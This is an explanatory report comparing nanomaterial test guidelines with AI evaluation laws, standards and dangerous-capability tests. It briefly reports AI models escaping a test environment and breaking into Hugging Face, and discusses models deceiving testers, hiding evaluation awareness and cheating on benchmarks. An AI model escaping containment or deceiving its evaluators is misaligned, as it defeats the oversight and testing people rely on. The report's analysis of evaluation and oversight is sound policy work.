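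*Digging below the surface*, a reply to this criticism, defends the silver data. It traced the dossier's results back to the original studies and assessed them with a separate quality checklist. It found that the studies were better than the dossier made them look, and at least as good as other published work on silver particles. It found the main fault in the reporting. This is a fair defence of the silver studies as research on silver, but it does not answer the objection that most of the programme's studies were not designed to evaluate the guidelines.

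The programme was supposed to provide information about the hazards of 11 materials and, at the same time, establish whether the tests worked. Checking the tests required reference results, and hardly any existed for nanomaterials.

The dossiers carried a warning against using them as a reference on the safety of particular nanomaterials. But Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, had already cited the OECD's preliminary findings in 2012 to support its view that there was no "nano effect", and argued against new legislation. Three environmental organisations later paid for a separate analysis of the dossiers. Their press release, ECOS's *11,500-page OECD dossiers on 11 nanomaterials are of "Little to No Value"* (2017), said that in most cases it was impossible to tell what material a laboratory had tested. These groups were campaigning for stricter rules, but their complaint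 about missing descriptions agrees with what Hansen and colleagues found.

### How the OECD amended its methods

The OECD dealt with sample preparation first. Its 2012 guidance covered how to suspend particles in a liquid and what to measure before and during a test. Hansen and colleagues checked the dossiers against 15 of its recommendations. The silver dossier addressed 11 of them, but most of the others addressed only four. Some of the studies were done before the guidance was published, so they could not have followed it. The Nanotechnology Industries Association (2026) announced a new edition of the guidance, dated 2025, in January 2026.

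Test Guideline 318 followed in 2017. Technicians disperse particles in water with a set acidity and salt content, then measure how much stays suspended over several hours. The result helps a laboratory predict whether the particles will stay in the water during a fish or algae test, but it does not show whether the material is harmful.

In 2018 the OECD published new versions of its guidelines for 28-day and 90-day inhalation studies. Laboratories following them measure how much of a poorly soluble material remains in the animals' lungs, so regulators have a delivered dose as well as the concentration in the air. The OECD then published three guidelines for measuring properties of the particles themselves. Those for surface area (Test Guideline 124) and size (125) appeared in 2022, and one for how strongly particles repel water (126) followed in 2023. The last is a partial substitute for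 the octanol test.

The OECD scheduled guidance for 2026 on what happens to swallowed particles in the intestine. This matters because a particle that dissolves completely there can be assessed much like an ordinary chemical, but one that doesn't may cross into the body intact.

New test guidelines took many years to produce. The 2009 review called for a standard way to estimate how much particles clump together, and Test Guideline 318 came eight years later. Size is the property that defines a nanomaterial, but the guideline for measuring it came 13 years after the review. A guideline for measuring how fast particles dissolve in natural waters was on the work programme in 2017 and still unfinished in August 2025.

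### Why the new methods took so long

Part of the delay was scientific. Light scattering, a common way of measuring particle size, works well only when the particles are stable in the liquid and similar in size. Rasmussen and colleagues warn that the method can greatly underestimate the number of small particles in a mixture. Electron microscopes show individual particles, but only as flat images, and technicians must dry the sample first, which can make the particles clump.

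NanoHarmony, an EU project that ran from 2020 to 2023, looked for the other causes. It worked on eight of the OECD's nanomaterial projects and consulted guideline developers, users and regulators. *Setting off on the right path*, by members of the project, reports that grants pay for inventing a method and sometimes for validating it, but usually run out before the member countries have finished commenting on the draft. Universities reward researchers for publications and new projects, so a scientist on a short contract has little reason to spend years revising an old method. Many scientists also do not know how the OECD's procedure works or what evidence it requires. Every guideline also needs the agreement of all the member countries.

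This evidence is mainly opinion, and the project acknowledges that its survey underrepresented small companies, contract laboratories and campaign groups. But others give similar reasons. The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2025), which took part in NanoHarmony, says the process often takes longer than a research project or a doctorate. The OECD told its Council in 2025 that the pace depended largely on what countries were willing to spend.

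Some European governments tried to get the missing nano-specific methods developed through the Malta Initiative, a voluntary network founded in 2017 that also includes the European Commission, industry associations and campaign groups. In March 2024 the network published a list of priorities based on a survey of 31 experts. By then, two related research projects, including NanoHarmony, had supported 13 OECD projects. RIVM (2024) reported that several of these OECD projects still needed work and that it was unclear who would pay for future projects.

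### Europe asks for the data first

The EU tightened its reporting rules for nanomaterials before these methods were ready. Its main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register their substances and submit safety data. Since 1 January 2020, an amendment adopted in 2018 has required them to report separately on each nanoform, meaning each nanoscale version of a substance. For example, a company can no longer assume that data on ordinary titanium dioxide cover the nanoscale kind.

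The amended law asks for several properties that had no nano-specific OECD guideline when it took effect:

| Property of the nanoform | OECD method for nanomaterials |
|---|---|
| Size distribution of the particles | Test Guideline 125, completed in 2022 |
| Surface area | Test Guideline 124, completed in 2022 |
| Surface treatment | Guidance still in progress in August 2025 |
| Dustiness (how easily a powder gets into the air) | Guideline expected in 2026 |

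Companies did have some standard measurement methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published one for surface area in 2010, and it had standards for some ways of measuring size. But different methods can give different results, which can affect whether a material legally counts as a nanomaterial. Under the European definition, it does if at least half of its particles are in the nanoscale range. A method that misses small particles could therefore make a nanomaterial appear to fall below that threshold.

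The EU and Germany told the OECD that companies registering nanomaterials were responsible for choosing suitable test guidelines, producing the data and showing that they managed the material safely. The authorities supplied guidance, added new OECD methods to European law as they became available, and funded much of the research needed to develop those methods. A study published more than three years after the REACH duties took effect still identified 11 needs for further action, affecting 22 of the EU's information requirements (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023, *Paper Proposes Further Actions to Harmonize Testing of Nanomaterials*).

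The European approach had an advantage over the American wait for hormone tests because companies had to describe their nanomaterials at once. Even if the toxicity data are poor, a basic description lets later readers work out what the laboratory tested. The lack of such descriptions was one of the worst faults of the OECD's dossiers. The new duties may also have encouraged governments to finish the methods, since the size and surface area guidelines arrived soon afterwards. But work on nanomaterial methods was under way before 2020, so the timing does not prove that the law had this effect.

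### Was it right to keep the old tests?

With the old guidelines still in place, regulators could demand data on nanomaterials without first creating a separate testing system. Other countries were still obliged to accept results obtained under a suitable guideline. Laboratories also used similar procedures for the nanoscale and larger forms of a substance, so regulators could compare the two. Such comparisons have shown that nanoscale metals and metal oxides are sometimes, but not always, more toxic than larger particles of the same substance, according to *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review whose contributors include European Commission and OECD staff.

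According to the review, some toxicologists thought the novelty of nanomaterials was exaggerated, because other chemicals had already raised many of the same issues. This supports amending the tests rather than starting again. If a rat develops inflammation after inhaling particles for 90 days, a pathologist can see it under a microscope without understanding the mechanism. The inhalation studies needed a better measure of dose but could keep the same definition of harm.

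The argument is weaker for tests on cells. According to the review, the available methods are generally not yet validated for nanomaterials, and suitable data sets for validating them are hard to find. In 2025 the OECD was still working to validate its cell test for chromosome damage for use with particles. Regulators want to replace animal studies with cell tests, so they increasingly depend on the methods that particles are most likely to disrupt.

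The OECD completed 15 nanomaterial projects between 2017 and 2024, but only six were test guidelines. The other nine were guidance documents, study reports and reviews, which don't carry the guidelines' obligation for countries to accept the resulting data. Four of the guidelines are for describing the particles or their behaviour in water, and only the two for inhalation studies measure harm. In the OECD's 2024 survey, two-thirds of the governments and authorities that responded thought the available methods still did not cover all their needs.

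The approach probably did the most harm in the early years, when laboratories ran unmodified tests and recorded the dose they had added. A false alarm such as the nanotube result tends to attract attention because somebody has a reason to check it. But a negative result from a tank where the particles had sunk looks like good news, and nobody can correct it later if the laboratory did not measure what was in the water.

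The amended methods are starting to run into the same problem. RIVM (2024) describes a study of a modified cellulose nanofibre in which the algae in the test made it hard to determine how much fibre was present. The researchers found a solution, but RIVM warns against applying the nano-specific guidelines indiscriminately to newer materials.

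## Which AI evaluation methods are being written into law and standards?

Lawmakers are requiring AI evaluations before specifying the methods, much as the EU did with nanomaterials. By early December 2026, the EU required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and Illinois had ordered yearly outside audits starting in 2028. Neither had named a test that every developer must run, or a score that would keep a model off the market. The closest equivalent to a fixed official test is a classified US government benchmark for hacking ability.

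### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. When the Act became law in August 2024, nobody had agreed on such protocols. That November, Paskov and colleagues wrote that no standards existed to promote the quality of the evaluations the Act required.

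The Act does contain one numerical threshold. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training computation is easy to count but only roughly indicates what a model can do. The threshold determines which developers must test their models, but not which results should cause alarm.

EU product laws normally rely on harmonised standards for technical detail. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Until a harmonised standard covers their models, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice instead. The Code was apparently still filling this gap in July 2026. When *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* described the EU's requirements on validity, it cited the Code and no harmonised standard. The guide comes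 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU.

The EU has started enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models without waiting for standards, but it has been more cautious with "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, largely because the standards that companies needed were not ready. This is similar to how the EPA waited for validated hormone tests. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

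### The Code of Practice

The details for general-purpose models are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer can demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way.

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct under the test's conditions. If a model fails a hacking task only because one of its tools crashed, the failure isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill.

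The appendix also covers elicitation, meaning how testers draw out a model's capabilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and match what a likely misuser could achieve. This can involve giving the model tools, more computing time or further training. Developers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers.

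Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, with two exemptions described in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a good deal while few people are qualified to do the work.

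These rules describe the qualities of a good evaluation but don't specify a particular evaluation to run. Developers have to decide which tasks to set and what evidence would demonstrate external validity, with little settled advice to draw on. Two months before the Code appeared, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices from statistics, psychology, biology and other fields that "may promote" the same three qualities.

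A requirement to use "state of the art" methods becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone having to amend the law. Replacing a fixed protocol can be slow. The OECD deleted the LD50 test ten years after introducing its first alternative. But a vague requirement is harder to enforce, because a developer and a regulator can disagree in good faith about what the state of the art is.

### Enforcement in Europe

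Developers have had to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

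The unit responsible for these evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit also depends on companies for information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

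The Commission's power to run its own evaluations may do more to standardise methods than Article 55 has done so far. Once the Commission has tested a few models, other developers will want to know which tests it used and will probably run the same ones before their own models are tested. Those tests could become the standard in practice without being validated.

### American laws regulate the evaluators

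California's SB 53 mainly standardises reporting. It lets companies design their own ways of managing risk but makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains this as a response to a dilemma in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

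Most of the newer laws and bills concern "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that would check AI systems against a set of requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Requirement | What it mainly fixes |
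|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Large developers disclose their safety practices and the evidence for them | The report |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Evaluators can apply for state recognition, but developers need not hire them | The evaluator |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Up to five approved evaluators assess AI systems in a voluntary pilot scheme | The evaluator, plus risk standards set by the state |
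| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large developers undergo a yearly outside audit on catastrophic risks from 2028 | The evaluator, in general terms |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Evaluators can apply for a voluntary licence | The evaluator |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed evaluators audit frontier models twice a year | The evaluator |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Licensed evaluators assess the largest developers every six months | The evaluator, with test standards to follow |

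Virginia has also commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

Legislators have a reason to start with the evaluators, because a state agency can already check an evaluator's expertise and finances but has no agreed list of good tests to impose. Kalkar and colleagues report that many of the bills acknowledge this gap and rely on existing federal, state and international guidance.

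A qualified evaluator can still use a bad test. Discussing laboratory accreditation, Kalkar and colleagues note that showing someone can apply a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion. SB 813 calls for evaluators with "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but an evaluator could document a method thoroughly without validating it. The laboratories that tested carbon nanotubes with the MTT assay could have documented their work perfectly and still counted living cells as dead.

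Illinois has gone furthest, since its audits will become compulsory in a little over a year. The law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but it does not appoint anyone to decide who is competent. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, and that the current pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they would examine.

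Connecticut's scheme is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. This could entrench whichever methods the first five evaluators use, just as fear of lawsuits helped keep the LD50 test in use. Ohio's bill would guard against this by letting the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete.

None of the laws in the table sets a test score that would trigger government action. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold based on harm. The government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, which could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Unlike the chemical cut-offs based on the LD50, this threshold would not tie the law to a particular test. But no current evaluation gives its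 result in deaths or dollars, so someone would have to judge which test results indicate a risk that large.

The FRONTIER AI Act would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop test standards and the Commerce Department license evaluators. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

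### The classified federal test

The federal government's own test covers only cyber capabilities. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

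Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval.

On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the tests were final but gave no details of the metrics or how agencies would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The government had also not said when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). As of 10 September, it had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

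This is probably the most complete case of standardization so far, because the order calls for a procedure, a threshold and a single authority to apply them. Agencies finished it in two months, whereas an OECD guideline takes years. They may already have had suitable benchmarks, but two months is hardly enough time for several independent laboratories to try a new test and compare results.

There are good reasons to keep some of the evaluation secret. Published hacking tasks could help attackers, and a developer could train a model on them and so inflate its score. Ring trial organisers also keep some information secret, but they publish the protocol and show independent reviewers all the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can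 catch an error.

If the test underestimates a model, the government may miss the chance to examine it early. Such an error does limited harm for now, because the scheme is voluntary and cannot block a release. The harm would be greater if Congress later attached legal duties to the same threshold.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate voluntary accord. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text adds that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

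In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Each company writes its own standards, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

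### Guidance on how to run a test

Evaluation procedures are becoming more uniform mainly through voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted *NIST AI 800-2*, on automated evaluations of language models. The international network's July 2026 guide builds on that document and still linked to its initial public draft. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the guide as the network's first agreed best practice. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

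The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark, often with another language model as the judge. The International Network advises evaluators to write down why they are testing the model and exactly what they want to measure, and then to check candidate benchmarks for construct validity, reading some of the questions where possible. A benchmark is a poor choice if the best models all get nearly full marks, or if a model may have seen the answers in training.

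In the next step, elicitation, evaluators may try different instructions and settings to improve the model's performance, but they should not do this on the questions that produce the final score. Otherwise the instructions could be tailored to those questions, and the score could overstate the model's general ability. The network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

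This protection makes the final score less precise when a benchmark is small. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final score. If the model answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 if all 200 questions were used. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions would not need to use most of them for tuning.

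During the final run, evaluators should repeat each question several times and keep full logs. They should record the exact model version and the company hosting it, because the same model can perform differently on different services. They should also compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements, report the uncertainty in the result, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, for instance by looking up the answers online.

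The guide is less strict about instructions to the model. Evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but the instructions may vary if the aim is to measure the most each model can do. Instructions that suit one model may suit another badly, and the second model's low score would then be a poor measure of its ability. Chemical guidelines can fix the procedure in much more detail because a chemical's toxicity does not depend on finding the right instructions. A completely uniform procedure for AI could make results easier to compare but make some of them less valid.

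Two evaluators could therefore follow the guide and still choose different benchmarks, settings and ways of combining repeated attempts. Their documentation should let a reader work out why their results differ, but it would not make the results interchangeable. No government has promised to accept such results the way OECD members accept one another's chemical data.

### What the guide leaves out

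The guide mostly covers tests of what a model can do when it answers questions. The network excluded several other subjects:

- propensity evaluations, its term for tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which include alignment evaluations
- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and works through long tasks
- red-teaming and other attempts to break a model's safeguards
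- uplift studies with human participants
- assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
- open-world evaluations, a newer approach that the network describes as still emerging
- the design of new evaluations
- the interpretation of results

The network started with automated tests, which was sensible because new evaluators are likely to run those first. It points out that many of its recommendations also apply to agentic tests, and it refers readers to *NIST AI 800-2* and other publications on agentic tests, and to RAND's suggestions for uplift studies. Its members plan to work on agentic capabilities next.

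Even so, the missing subjects include most of the tests that bear directly on serious harm. Multiple-choice questions about virology can show what a model knows, but an uplift study tests more directly whether that knowledge would help someone in a laboratory. The network warns that a decision to automate can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily mark over what they want to measure.

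The last exclusion matters most for regulation. Toxicologists use a fixed rule to classify a skin-allergy test as positive or negative, and researchers have estimated how often that classification is wrong. An evaluation that follows the AI guide ends with a score and an account of how the evaluator obtained it, so the regulator still has to decide whether the model is dangerous.

In October 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out a plan to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. Under this plan, experts would agree informally on a practice before it was officially adopted, but they would not necessarily validate it. Experts can agree on a practice that nobody has checked against real outcomes, as toxicologists did for decades with the Draize test.

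### Where the law assumes methods that do not exist

Very little AI evaluation is standardised yet compared with the testing covered by the OECD's test guidelines. Developers can still change their public tests freely, so there is little lock-in. Some legal duties already depend on methods that researchers have not worked out, which is a more immediate problem.

Under these duties, developers of the most advanced models in the EU must take measures against the loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, Xinhua reports. To assess the risk of losing control, they need to know how a model tends to behave when it has the opportunity to escape supervision. This requires propensity tests, for which the network has not yet agreed on even basic guidance.

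The Code's rule on deception raises a similar problem. To minimise the risk that a model misleads its testers, a developer needs a way to tell when the model is misleading them. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network cautions that the absence of such remarks does not rule out evaluation awareness. It describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open line of research. A developer can therefore try in good faith to comply without being able to show that it succeeded.

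American auditors will face a wider gap, because they have to judge whether a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk is sound. Congress asked for validated tests when it ordered hormone screening of pesticides, but Kalkar and colleagues list no American AI law or bill that makes validation a condition of using a test. They also write that the institutions for establishing validity do not exist. Illinois's first auditors will have to choose their own methods in 2028, and if nothing better is available by then, later standards may well start from those methods.

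## How well do tests of dangerous capabilities measure the danger?

Illinois's auditors and Europe's developers will mostly have to choose from tests that already exist. Regulators want to know how likely someone is to be hurt, and inferring that from a test score takes several steps.

| Step | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| From the test questions to a skill | The model memorised the answers, or the questions cover only part of the skill |
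| From the skill to a real task | The task also needs things the questions left out, such as practised hands |
| From the task to a person carrying it out | The person lacks materials, money or helpers |
| From an attempt to harm | The attempt fails, or someone stops it |

Researchers have studied the questions at length and have begun to run trials of real tasks. They rely mostly on expert judgement for what happens after that.

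### Do the questions measure a skill?

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found evidence of construct validity in only about half of the articles. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from older ones. Reuse makes contamination more likely, meaning that the model learned from text containing the questions or answers, so its score partly measures memory.

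These figures cover benchmarks published up to 2024 on all subjects, not the private tests that developers run for biological or hacking ability. They are also approximate, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately on how to classify it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different things should agree less. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because a reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test about as well as it did with another reasoning test. In some cases, agreement depended more on a shared format, such as multiple choice, than on a shared subject.

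BBQ is a widely used test of social bias, and often the only one that companies report for a new commercial model. When scored for accuracy, its ranking of models was closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from the other bias tests.

Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since two benchmarks can define "bias" differently and both be reasonable. The study also left out exercises with more than one exchange, so it provides little evidence about tests in which a model works its way through a computer network.

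### Biology on a screen and in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay on biology trials published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Uplift studies test whether a model with such a score can help someone.

Language models can greatly help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The study was small, with 10 people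 who alternated between the two conditions and 47 who typically did one task each. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early.

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

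| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. For the main outcome, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead.

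Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing how few people had finished, they chose to pool all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

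The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of the time, but weak evidence against a modest one. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. By December 2026, all of these models were at least a year old, and developers had released several newer generations.

### Was the laboratory really the obstacle?

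A plausible explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing. This is consistent with the trial, in which both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported another cause. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. Before starting it, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the language-model group requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

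But many people had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so their success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models explains part of the difference, but the people who avoided it may also have been more careful at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. They re-examined the 2025 trial but did not test newer models with new participants, so the size of any increase is unknown.

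Newer models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked what to do next. The records were unpublished, partly so that models could not have memorised the answers. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. Professional scientists seem to notice a similar gap. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

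### From a plan to an attack

Someone who can do the laboratory work still needs equipment, materials and a way to use the result. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial did not measure whether people could get these things themselves.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the process, but only through written plans. Amazon and a consultancy ran the study, in which people with limited technical education played attackers and planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had a pre-release model and others had only a search engine. Experts scored the plans and estimated their chances of success without knowing which group had written them.

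The plans written with the model sometimes received instruction ratings comparable to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. If they had measured only the quality of the instructions, they might have reported a danger in more of the four domains. The experts' estimates are hard to check because no one will carry out the plans.

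Forecasts address the final step, from a capable person to actual harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked people what it would mean if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that language models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, and forecasting has a poor record in this area. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks in the original trial.

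### Hacking tests and real software

Evaluators of hacking ability can get closer to the real task because they can test a model on software that people use, but it can still be hard to tell what a higher score means in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026.

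Epoch AI, a research group, distinguished between finding software flaws and exploiting known ones. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. No public benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models.

Epoch AI therefore looked at what happened when companies used Mythos Preview. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The model's ability may not fully explain this increase, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a budget that large. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried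 Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

The British government's AI Security Institute used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a sequence of steps. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these. But Quinn reported for a news site that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models is firmer evidence that models can get into a real company's systems, although nobody had planned it as a test.

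### How much the procedure matters

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but if a law set a threshold of 80% on a test like it, the choice of setup would determine whether the model exceeded the threshold.

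The adapted setup comes closer to showing the most this model can do. For a dangerous capability, that usually matters more than a fair comparison between models, because a determined attacker will also adapt the setup. This is why evaluators put so much work into elicitation. Sometimes a small change is enough. Reilly and colleagues found through one-sentence hints that their agents already had knowledge they had failed to use.

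Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Some of the hacking benchmarks that Epoch AI combined allow only one attempt, and others count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent. It would score 10% with one attempt, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. The score from many attempts is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the single-attempt score is more relevant when the first failure sets off an alarm.

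Another difficulty with uplift studies is that their results depend partly on how well participants use the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. In the on-screen study, the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

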